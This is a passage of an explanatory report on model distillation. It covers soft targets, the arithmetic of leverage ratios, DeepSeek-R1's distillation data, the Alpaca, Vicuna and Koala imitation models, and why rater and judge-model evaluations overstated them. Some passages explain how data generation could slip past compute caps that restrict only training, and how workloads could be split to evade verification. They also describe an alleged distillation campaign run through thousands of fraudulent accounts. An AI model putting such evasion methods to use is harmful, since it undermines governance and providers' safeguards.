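# How much capability distillation and synthetic data transfer per unit of generation compute

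## What distillation is and why its compute is counted separately

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger, or better at something, and the student's developer wants part of that ability without repeating the training that produced it. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones that cost less to run. They can also distil a competitor's model if they can get enough answers out of it, a possibility that has drawn the attention of trade officials as well as engineers since early 2025.

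When a developer saves the teacher's text and trains on it, the text is a kind of synthetic data, which means training text that a model has written or rewritten. Producing it takes compute, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a modern AI chip performs by the trillion every second. Training the teacher usually took far more FLOP. How much a developer can gain from a strong model just by using it depends on how these two amounts compare and how much ability the student ends up with.

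### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it scores every entry in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To produce text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The model's parameters are the numbers inside it that determine the scores. Large models typically have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion.

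In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next in the text. The penalty is −log p, and training adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces it. Repeating this step over the whole body of text gives the model its general knowledge of language and the world.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same penalty to a much smaller collection of example inputs and outputs, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from example answers. A software test, a human rater or another AI model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

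All of these procedures are training because they change the parameters. Inference means running a finished model with its parameters fixed, as when someone asks a chatbot a question.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, working at Google, named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), but credited the underlying idea to earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Averaging the predictions of many large networks improves accuracy, but serving such an ensemble to many users takes too much compute, so they trained one small network to reproduce the ensemble's predictions.

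An ordinary label, or hard target, gives only the correct answer, such as "BMW" for a picture of a BMW. A trained network also assigns small, unequal probabilities to the wrong answers. "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives the example of a BMW that has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but one still many times greater than its chance of being mistaken for a carrot. The full list of probabilities, called a soft target, therefore records which things the large network treats as similar.

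Some of these probabilities are so small that they barely affect training. Raising a setting called temperature, T, makes them larger. The network divides each score z by T before converting it, so answer i gets probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). Take three answers with scores of 5, 2 and 0. At the normal setting of T = 1, their probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At T = 5, they are 52%, 29% and 19%, so the order among the wrong answers has a real effect on training. The student trains at the higher temperature and returns to T = 1 when it is used.

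Soft targets can carry a surprising amount of information. Hinton and colleagues trained a speech recogniser of about 85 million parameters on only 3% of its training set. With hard targets, it reached 44.5% accuracy on test frames (short slices of audio), compared with 58.9% for the same model trained on all the data. With soft targets on the same 3%, it reached 57.0%, recovering about 87% of the lost accuracy. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from a set of handwritten digits before training a student on it. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, but only after they corrected its bias against the missing digit, and they chose the size of the correction using that same test set. The student had learned about 3s from the probability the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

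The speech result is easy to overinterpret because the soft targets came from a model trained on the full data, so information from the other 97% did reach the student, in compressed form, through the teacher. The compute for that compression had already been spent training the teacher. Distillation is economically attractive because it reuses that earlier computation, but this also means that the student's own training compute understates the total that went into it.

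### Learning from the teacher's text

In a language model, the same idea applies token by token. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) write the ordinary penalty as −Σ eₐ log qₐ, summed over every token a in the vocabulary. Here qₐ is the student's probability for token a, and eₐ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the rest. Distillation replaces eₐ with the teacher's probability for token a, so it requires the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. A developer has these for its own models and for any model whose parameters are public, but most outside customers of a commercial model receive only the text.

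Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, showed how to distill a machine translation model using only the text it generates. They trained a teacher, had it translate every sentence in the training set, and then trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. In principle the student should match the teacher's probabilities for every possible translation of a sentence, but the number of possible translations grows exponentially with length. Kim and Rush instead used only the best translation found by searching the teacher's likely outputs, and trained the student to minimize −log p, where p is the probability the student assigns to that translation. *KD4MT*, a survey of distillation for machine translation, describes the approach as data augmentation (*KD4MT*, 2026), since the developer needs only sentences to translate and the teacher supplies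 the translations.

Kim and Rush found that training a student on the teacher's translations beat matching the teacher's probabilities word by word on English to German, and did about as well on Thai to English. This worked even though, as they acknowledged, one sentence seems a poor substitute for a whole distribution. In their German-to-English measurements, the translation the teacher produced by always choosing the most likely next word held on average only 1.3% of the total probability. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. Translation is a narrow task, so these results do not settle how well training on text alone works for a general assistant, but they show that a student can learn a great deal without ever seeing the teacher's probabilities.

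To illustrate the difference, suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the student model gives Sydney too high a probability. The figures in this example are invented.

| Next token | Student before training | Target from the teacher's probabilities | Target from the teacher's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
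| All other tokens | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |

Training moves each score in proportion to the gap between its target and the student's current probability. Both kinds of example raise Canberra's score and lower Sydney's. The text gives Sydney a target of zero, the same as any nonsense word, while from the probabilities the student also learns that Sydney is the natural mistake and Melbourne a rarer one. A developer who sees only text could recover some of this information by giving the teacher the same prompt a hundred times, since it would answer Canberra about ninety times and Sydney about seven. Kim and Rush mention sampling from the teacher as an alternative to using its single best translation, but each sample requires running the teacher again.

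One advantage of text is that an answer to a hard question may include pages of working, and the student trains on every token of it. Any student can also train on text, whatever its design or vocabulary.

The term "distillation" has broadened and now covers training on a teacher's probabilities, answers, written-out reasoning or scores. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard*, a January 2025 article drawing on Reuters, described distillation as a stronger model grading a newer one's answers, and said that most academics had previously used the word differently.

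### Why generating data counts as inference

A distillation project relies on three amounts of compute. The teacher's training compute has already been used when the project starts. Generation compute is the FLOP used to run the teacher to produce data, including outputs the developer later discards. Student training compute is the FLOP used to train the student on the remaining data. The leverage ratio is the teacher's training compute divided by the generation compute. It doesn't measure what share of the teacher's ability the student acquires.

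Counting these together would hide when distillation is worthwhile. Busbridge and colleagues found that if a teacher already exists or will serve several students, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary pretraining is the better use of the same resources.

The separation has legal consequences too, because many proposals to slow AI development restrict training models but not running existing ones. The idea of a worldwide compute limit dates back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes mechanisms to block training runs that exceed a critical amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the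 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters.

Writing a million worked solutions doesn't change a teacher model's parameters. On a plain reading this work is inference, so a rule that restricts training but permits inference could allow it. The rule would still cover the student's training, but that may take little compute. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) avoids this gap by proposing that an international agency oversee both the training and the running of AI systems, which would require reporting on far more activity.

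*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examined the European Union's AI Act and US Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order that a later administration revoked. Neither made clear how to count the reuse of a teacher model that itself fell below the compute threshold. The paper recommended that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer builds on an existing model.

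Measurements at the data centre would not easily show whether a cluster is generating training data or serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that coarse signals such as power draw may reveal whether chips are developing AI or deploying it. A cluster that generates training data would presumably register as deployment, since the chips do the same work whether an answer goes to a customer or into a file. Job size is also a weak clue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its use between states as having low feasibility, because a single operator can split a large workload into small ones that look innocuous. Data generation is easy to split this way, since one prompt seldom depends on the answer to another.

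An answer becomes training data when somebody later decides to train a model on it, perhaps in another country. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, describes a case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

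### Catching up, gaining a skill and moving the frontier

How much this matters depends on what the student model becomes. Public debate tends to conflate three outcomes, and the evidence differs for each. A weak model may partly catch up with a strong one. A rival already near the frontier, meaning the level of the best existing models, may gain a specific skill it lacked. Or someone may move the frontier by producing a model that can do what no earlier model could. Export controls on chips lose much of their force if rivals catch up. A training cap meant to stop AI from growing more capable than it is today fails in that purpose only if the frontier moves.

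The evidence is best for catching up, because researchers can test it in a controlled way. They train a base model (the student before distillation) on the teacher's output, then compare the student's scores before and after training with the teacher's on the same test. The speech and translation results come from comparisons like this, and Asia Financial reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had drastically improved a smaller model with fewer than a million samples from a larger one. The meaning of these gains is disputed because a modern base model has already been through long pretraining. A modest set of examples may only bring out an ability the model already had, which researchers call elicitation.

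The public record on distillation by rivals near the frontier consists largely of accusations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says the campaigns mainly targeted coding, the use of software tools and the reasoning that lets a model work through long tasks on its own, and that they collected written-out reasoning and grades as well as plain answers.

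Anthropic is an interested party. Its figures describe what the accounts requested, and it published no measurement of how much the rivals' models improved as a result. Only the rivals could measure that cleanly, by training the same model with and without the Claude data. A US official told Reuters, in the report The Straits Times carried, that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

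The claim that distillation could move the frontier is the hardest to support, because copying an existing model offers no obvious way to surpass it. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, relays a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, who banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly thinks that distilling Claude lets a company keep closing the gap but makes it difficult to get ahead. This is a third-hand account of an executive's opinion, and laboratory results complicate it. Busbridge and colleagues observed some students that predicted text better than their teachers did, but those teachers were research models with at most a few billion parameters. A student that beats its teacher moves the frontier only if the teacher was already at the frontier. Crediting the generated data would also require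 ruling out the extra training or a better algorithm as the cause.

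## Counting generation compute against the teacher's training compute

Developers rarely publish a teacher's training compute or the compute used to generate a dataset, but anyone can estimate both from the teacher's size and the number of tokens it processed.

### Deriving the ratio

A language model does nearly all its arithmetic by multiplying numbers by its parameters and adding up the products. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process a token and about 2NT FLOP to generate T tokens.

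Training begins with the same forward pass. The program then works backwards through the model to find how a small change in each parameter would have altered the penalty. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, because at each layer the program calculates corrections for that layer's parameters and also an error signal for the layer before it. Training therefore costs about 6N FLOP per token, and pretraining on D tokens costs about 6ND. Dividing one cost by the other gives:

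leverage ratio ≈ 6ND / 2NT = 3D / T

The teacher's size cancels out of the ratio of generation compute to training compute. A teacher with a billion parameters and one with a trillion have the same ratio if they were pretrained on the same number of tokens and then generated the same amount of data.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in these formulas counts only the active parameters, the ones that a single token passes through. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) plots the forward-pass compute of well-known models. Dense models, which use every parameter for every token, lie close to 2N, while mixture-of-experts models fall far below 2N when N counts all their parameters.

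Training a student with M active parameters on T tokens takes about 6MT FLOPs per pass. If the teacher has N active parameters, E passes take 3EM/N times the compute needed to generate the data once. With two passes, training the student takes more compute than generating its data if the student has more than a sixth of the teacher's active parameters.

### What the approximation leaves out

Processing a prompt token takes about as much compute as generating a token, so strictly speaking T should include the prompts. This makes little difference for a short question with a long worked answer. But to summarize a 50,000-token document in 500 tokens, the teacher processes 50,500 tokens.

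The formula also ignores attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute for DeepSeek's V3 model at 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, while 6N gives 222 billion. If attention accounts for the whole difference, it adds about 9 billion FLOP per token to a forward pass that otherwise takes 74 billion. Scaled in proportion to length, it would add about 75 billion per token for an answer of 32,768 tokens, which would double the compute needed for generation.

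The size of this correction depends on the teacher's design. A September 2026 report, listed on the *AI scaling* page of the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the delay caused by long texts grew with the square of their length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to length for Anthropic's Claude 5. Delay is not the same as FLOP, but the contrast suggests that one correction won't fit every teacher.

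Discarded answers can affect the ratio much more. In rejection sampling, the developer generates several answers and keeps only those that pass a check. If each kept answer takes k attempts of similar length, generation compute rises to 2NTk and the ratio falls to 3D/(kT). Checking a number against an answer key takes almost no compute, but using a second model as the checker adds a forward pass over every attempt.

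The teacher's reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the ratio, because 6ND covers only pretraining. If reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, the true ratio is twice 3D/T.

The same number of FLOP can also take very different amounts of chip time. Zhao and colleagues explain that when a model writes one token at a time, memory speed is usually the limit, and much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle. Generation therefore tends to look larger relative to training when measured in chip-hours or dollars than in FLOP.

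### DeepSeek-R1's 800,000 examples

R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, makes a good worked example because the company published most of the inputs. DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3, so the two are the same size. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, out of 671 billion in total, and 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens. The pretraining cost was therefore about:

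6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Other estimates are close to this. The per-token compute figure from Zhao and colleagues gives 3.7 × 10²⁴. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different formula to reach 2.9 × 10²⁴, which it converts to about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Scher and colleagues put R1 at roughly 4 × 10²⁴.

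DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models on a set of 804,745 examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), these averaged 5,355 tokens, which makes about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Some 94% of the tokens belong to mathematics, code, science and logic problems, most of them with long reasoning traces. The rest cover writing, factual questions and similar tasks, and DeepSeek reused part of that material from V3's own training set. Writing all 4.3 billion tokens once would cost:

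2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The leverage ratio is then about 10,300. Including the prompts barely changes it, because mathematics prompts in the collection DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning averaged 122 tokens, while mathematics examples in the fine-tuning set averaged about 6,100.

The largest student built on an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B, has about 32 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. DeepSeek reports two to three passes over the data, so training it took between 1.7 × 10²¹ and 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. At two passes, training took about five times as much compute as generating the data once, and the two steps together used about 0.06% of the teacher's pretraining compute.

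The main unknown is how much generated text DeepSeek discarded. It sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt, kept only the correct ones, and removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read, but did not publish the number of attempts. The table gives the leverage ratio for 804,745 kept examples under a range of assumptions, including longer examples than DeepSeek reported.

| Mean tokens per example | 1 attempt per kept answer | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
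|---|---|---|---|
| 5,355 (reported) | 10,300 | 2,600 | 640 |
| 8,000 | 6,900 | 1,700 | 430 |
| 16,000 | 3,400 | 860 | 220 |

DeepSeek's own record of chip time helps narrow this down. The company used about 5,000 Nvidia H800 GPU-hours to create its fine-tuning data and 2.664 million to pretrain V3, about 530 times as many. Chips generating text rarely do more arithmetic per hour than chips in training. If the 5,000 hours include the rejected attempts, the leverage ratio was probably at least about 530, and DeepSeek made at most about 19 attempts per kept answer. The ratio would then lie between 530 and 10,300. At the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes, the data cost about $10,000 to create.

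Reinforcement learning for R1 and its experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, took 142,000 GPU-hours, which adds only about 5% to the total for training V3. This was still far more compute than generating the distillation data took. For R1-Zero alone, DeepSeek sampled 512 answers at each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

### Queries, prompts and tokens

DeepSeek kept 804,745 answers, but we can't tell from that count how many times it ran the teacher or how many different problems it used. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) distinguish the query budget of someone distilling a commercial model, which is the total number of calls to the teacher, from the data budget, which is the number of distinct prompts available. They point out that good prompts are costly to produce at scale, so a distiller may be able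 to afford many more calls than it has prompts.

Suppose a developer can make 160,000 calls to the teacher. It could send 10,000 problems 16 times each, or 160,000 problems once each. Generation compute is the same if the answers are equally long, but the two datasets could teach a student quite different things. Repeated calls let the developer discard wrong answers and keep several solutions to the same problem. A single call per problem covers more problems but leaves no correct solution for those the teacher gets wrong.

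The number of exchanges doesn't determine generation compute, because an exchange may contain fifty tokens or fifty thousand. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges with Claude, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens from them, or roughly 7,700 per exchange. Claude's size is secret, but the leverage ratio (the teacher's training compute divided by generation compute) doesn't depend on it. If the teacher was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, an illustrative figure, generating 100 billion tokens would give a ratio of 450.

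### Why a high ratio does not mean a large transfer

The leverage ratio rises as the developer generates less data, and it doesn't depend on how useful the data is. A single R1 example of average length has a ratio of about 8 billion, but a student would learn almost nothing from it.

The ratio of 10,300 also leaves out the compute used to pretrain the student, so it doesn't mean that DeepSeek reproduced R1 with one ten-thousandth of the compute. If Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3, the student's pretraining took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 86% of the teacher's. Distillation then added less than a thousandth of that, so nobody can credit the student's abilities to the 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP of generated text without first establishing what the base model could do.

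### Measuring what the student gained

A more useful measure would express the student's improvement in units of compute, so that it can be compared with the compute used to produce it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) does this with the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained efficiently with compute C scores higher after an improvement such as distillation, the gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training compute needed to reach the higher score without the improvement. Suppose a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 40% on a test, and distillation raises this to 55%. If other models in the family need 5 × 10²³ FLOP to reach 55% by ordinary training, distillation has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

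Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of about 10 across a range of benchmarks for small models fine-tuned on a larger model's detailed explanations. The one-time fine-tuning took about 2.5% of the original training compute. Their framework counts only fine-tuning in this figure, so the teacher's generation compute must be counted separately.

The researchers ran no experiments and worked from results in other papers. They often had enough data only for a lower bound, and said they did not have high confidence in any individual estimate. The gain also depends heavily on the benchmark. Training a model to follow instructions using human examples and ratings gave a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following, but none on many standard language tests. A gain of 10 on one benchmark therefore doesn't mean the model is generally as good as one trained with ten times the compute.

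In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI ran into the same difficulty with R1's students. Distillation appeared to cut the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. After looking at broader evidence, which it called patchy, Epoch AI thought several-fold savings were possible but doubted that distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommended a tenfold allowance to regulators but acknowledges a similar weakness, that current estimates of compute savings come from experiments not designed to measure them.

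A student that learns from reasoning traces to write thousands of tokens before answering also uses more compute each time it runs. Part of its higher score comes from this extra compute, which neither the leverage ratio nor the compute-equivalent gain includes. Davidson and colleagues list the compute needed to run a model separately and assumed that learning from a teacher doesn't increase it, but their 2023 estimate predates R1's long traces.

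Matthew Barnett took a longer view in Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023). He defined adjusted compute, A, as the compute needed to reach a model's performance by training from scratch. Dividing it by the compute actually spent, C, gives a ratio A/C that exceeds 1 when reusing an older model helps. In his model, a developer trains a new system each year with the previous one as its teacher:

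Aₙ = Cₙ + αAₙ₋₁

Here α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old model's adjusted compute that carries over. If the compute budget grows by a factor r each year, A/C settles at r/(r − α). If budgets grow 4.2-fold a year, even perfect reuse (α = 1) gives a ratio of only about 1.3. Barnett expected modest benefits because last year's adjusted compute is too small relative to this year's budget to add much.

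Barnett's calculation describes a leading developer reusing its own older models. The result changes if a developer learns from a stronger rival, for example one with ten times its training compute. Applying the same equation once, with the rival's model in place of last year's, gives A/C = 1 + 10α. Carrying over 30% of the teacher's adjusted compute would therefore make the student's adjusted compute four times its own training compute. Barnett did not model this case, and the result depends on α, which he treated as an assumption and said needed better estimates.

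A more direct measure is the share of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closes. If the base model scores 40%, the distilled student 70% and the teacher 80%, distillation has closed 30 of 40 points, or 75% of the gap. The 87% recovery in Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment is a similar measure. Dividing the share closed by generation compute gives the average share closed per FLOP.

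That average can mislead, since the first few thousand examples may produce most of the gain. Training copies of the same base model on progressively larger portions of the data would show where returns begin to fall. Measuring the gain also requires a score for the undistilled base model, which published comparisons sometimes omit. Epoch AI's table, for example, gives scores for R1 and its Qwen students but not for the models DeepSeek started from. A fair test would also train another copy of the base model on the same prompts with answers from a different source, to separate the teacher's contribution from the effect of extra training on similar problems.

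## Imitating a chatbot's answers: Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and Orca

In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Within weeks, university groups were fine-tuning LLaMA on answers written by OpenAI's models, and several announced chatbots that raters liked about as much as OpenAI's. These projects were an early public test of how much ability a model can gain from training on a stronger model's text, and their first results turned out to be far too favourable.

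### Alpaca and the self-instruct procedure

Alpaca was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and answers, all written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) adapted the procedure from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) to produce them, so that people did not have to write thousands of instructions by hand.

The procedure starts from a pool of 175 seed tasks, each a human-written instruction with a worked example. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, usually six written by humans and two by the model, and prompts the model to continue the list with new ones. The model then writes any input a new task needs, such as a sentence to correct, and the answer. A filter drops instructions worded too much like one already in the pool and those a text model can't carry out, such as describing a picture. The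 remaining tasks join the pool, and the cycle repeats.

The Stanford team simplified this by requesting 20 instructions at a time and only one example of each. Generating the 52,000 examples cost less than $500 in OpenAI fees. Training took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

An Alpaca instruction and its answer together averaged about 92 tokens, according to a comparison of training datasets by Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, if its lengths are in tokens. That makes about 4.8 million tokens in all. OpenAI has not published how much text it used to pretrain text-davinci-003, but it gave 300 billion tokens for the earlier GPT-3. With that as a stand-in for D, the earlier formula gives:

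leverage ratio ≈ 3D / T = 3 × (300 × 10⁹) / (4.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 190,000

This leaves out prompts and rejected instructions. OpenAI's list price was then $0.02 per thousand tokens, including prompts, so $500 bought at most 25 million tokens. Under the same assumption about pretraining, the ratio was at least 36,000.

Five of the student authors compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised by this and warned that the test was small. They also found that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

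A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Alpaca a strong open source instruction following model* quoted the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought people had not realised how much such cheap fine-tuning mattered.

In the original self-instruct experiment, Wang, Kordi and colleagues trained GPT-3 on its own output, with no stronger teacher. Its score for overlap with reference answers on unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, even though an expert who checked 200 of the generated examples found only 54% valid in every part. Before this training, GPT-3 had mostly written irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop. Much of the gain must have come from eliciting abilities GPT-3 already had, since it could hardly have learned new facts from itself. Some of Alpaca's improvement over LLaMA probably had the same cause.

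### Vicuna and Koala

The next two projects used conversations that already existed. *Vicuna* (2023), by a group of university researchers called LMSYS, describes fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training took a day on eight A100s and cost about $300. LMSYS paid nothing to generate the data, because OpenAI had already run ChatGPT for ordinary users.

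To evaluate Vicuna, the team had GPT-4 write 80 questions and score the answers in pairs, each out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. This led to the widely repeated claim that Vicuna has 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In a footnote to that claim, LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

The scores behind it were unstable. GPT-4 gave Vicuna 704 points when comparing it with a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca, but 638 when comparing it with ChatGPT. Undistilled LLaMA scored 513 to Vicuna's 694, or about 74%, so a model could get a respectable percentage without learning anything from ChatGPT. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code, and that Vicuna was poor at mathematics and reasoning.

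Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, Berkeley, trained two versions of *Koala*, also using the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. The first used about 30,000 ShareGPT dialogues and a public collection of questions answered by both ChatGPT and people. The second added Alpaca's data and several open datasets, many with human ratings. Two passes over the data took six hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

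About 100 crowdworkers compared the second version of Koala with Alpaca and ChatGPT, using two sets of 180 prompts. It matched or beat ChatGPT in over half the cases. The first version did slightly better than the second, though Geng and colleagues said the difference might not be significant. They left out coding questions because crowdworkers couldn't reliably check the answers, so the test omitted one of the subjects most likely to expose a weaker model's mistakes. They also suspected that small models learn a large model's confident style before its accuracy.

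### What the raters missed

All five researchers behind Koala soon worked on a more sceptical study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data, most of it from ShareGPT, public chat servers and the question collection used for Koala.

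The human ratings were again high. About 70 crowdworkers judged answers to 255 prompts and rated around 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern. The team then ran tests with known answers: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), Natural Questions (facts found in Wikipedia) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Training on broad imitation data didn't improve accuracy on any of them, and in some cases more data made the model worse.

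The team also had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions itself, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | Questions and answers resembling the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on the matching questions closed 7 of the 11 points (64%) between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT. Training on the broad conversations widened the gap to 16 points, although there were far more conversations than matching questions.

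Raters missed the errors because the students had learned how ChatGPT's answers look. When ChatGPT answered with a list, undistilled LLaMA did so 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 classed 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before imitation training and 99% after 20 million tokens. In one example, ChatGPT and the student both explained a reinforcement learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the student's explanation was completely wrong while ChatGPT's was mostly right. A crowdworker without training in the subject would have had little besides the layout to judge them by.

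Using GPT-4 as the judge didn't remove the problem. LMSYS's follow-up, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), padded 23 answers with repeated list items to test whether judge models prefer longer answers. The padding could fool all the judges, though it fooled GPT-4 much less often than the others.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues found a related pattern in 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models trained on different datasets. How often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in them. GPT-4 preferred the answers of the model trained on ShareGPT to those of text-davinci-003 70.5% of the time, compared with 35% for a model trained on a mixture of human-written data. But the ShareGPT model scored 27 on grade-school mathematics and the human-data model scored 38.5, so the pattern is unlikely to arise only because better models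 write richer answers.

No standard correction for answer length would fix the old ratings, because later judge models differ in their length bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that several favoured expanded answers, a Claude model leaned towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

### Better base models or more imitation data

In Gudibande and colleagues' tests, enlarging the base model improved scores much more reliably than adding imitation data did. They concluded that open developers should focus on building better base models. In their view, pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge, and fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to draw on it. Their imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than a pretraining set, so they thought it unreasonable to expect it to supply the knowledge LLaMA lacked. Imitation data could even do harm, because when a teacher's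 answer contains a fact missing from the student's knowledge, the student may learn to guess and state its guesses confidently.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues also found evidence that the base model matters. They fine-tuned four models of similar size on the same mixture of human-written and GPT-written data, then averaged each model's scores on six tests.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Average after the same fine-tuning |
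|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

The fine-tuning data can't explain the 23-point spread, because the models were all fine-tuned on the same mixture, but they differ in more than the amount of pretraining. The largest LLaMA averaged 56.7, well below ChatGPT's 72.3.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues disagreed that imitation teaches only style. In their experiments, training on ShareGPT data raised the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 42.3 to 49.3 on MMLU and from 14.5 to 27 on grade-school mathematics. It also improved coding, but lowered the score on a test of questions in 11 languages from 43.2 to 30.5.

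Part of the disagreement may come from how the two teams ran MMLU. Gudibande and colleagues put five solved questions in each prompt, which shows a base model what kind of answer to give. Wang, Ivison and colleagues gave none, so fine-tuning could raise the score just by teaching the answer format. That doesn't explain the mathematics result, because both the base and fine-tuned models saw eight worked examples. The conclusion that broad imitation fails is therefore too strong for some skills, although it holds up well for factual knowledge.

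Gudibande and colleagues also tried only one way of learning from ChatGPT. They noted that using the teacher to score the student's answers, or choosing the questions more cleverly, might work better.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

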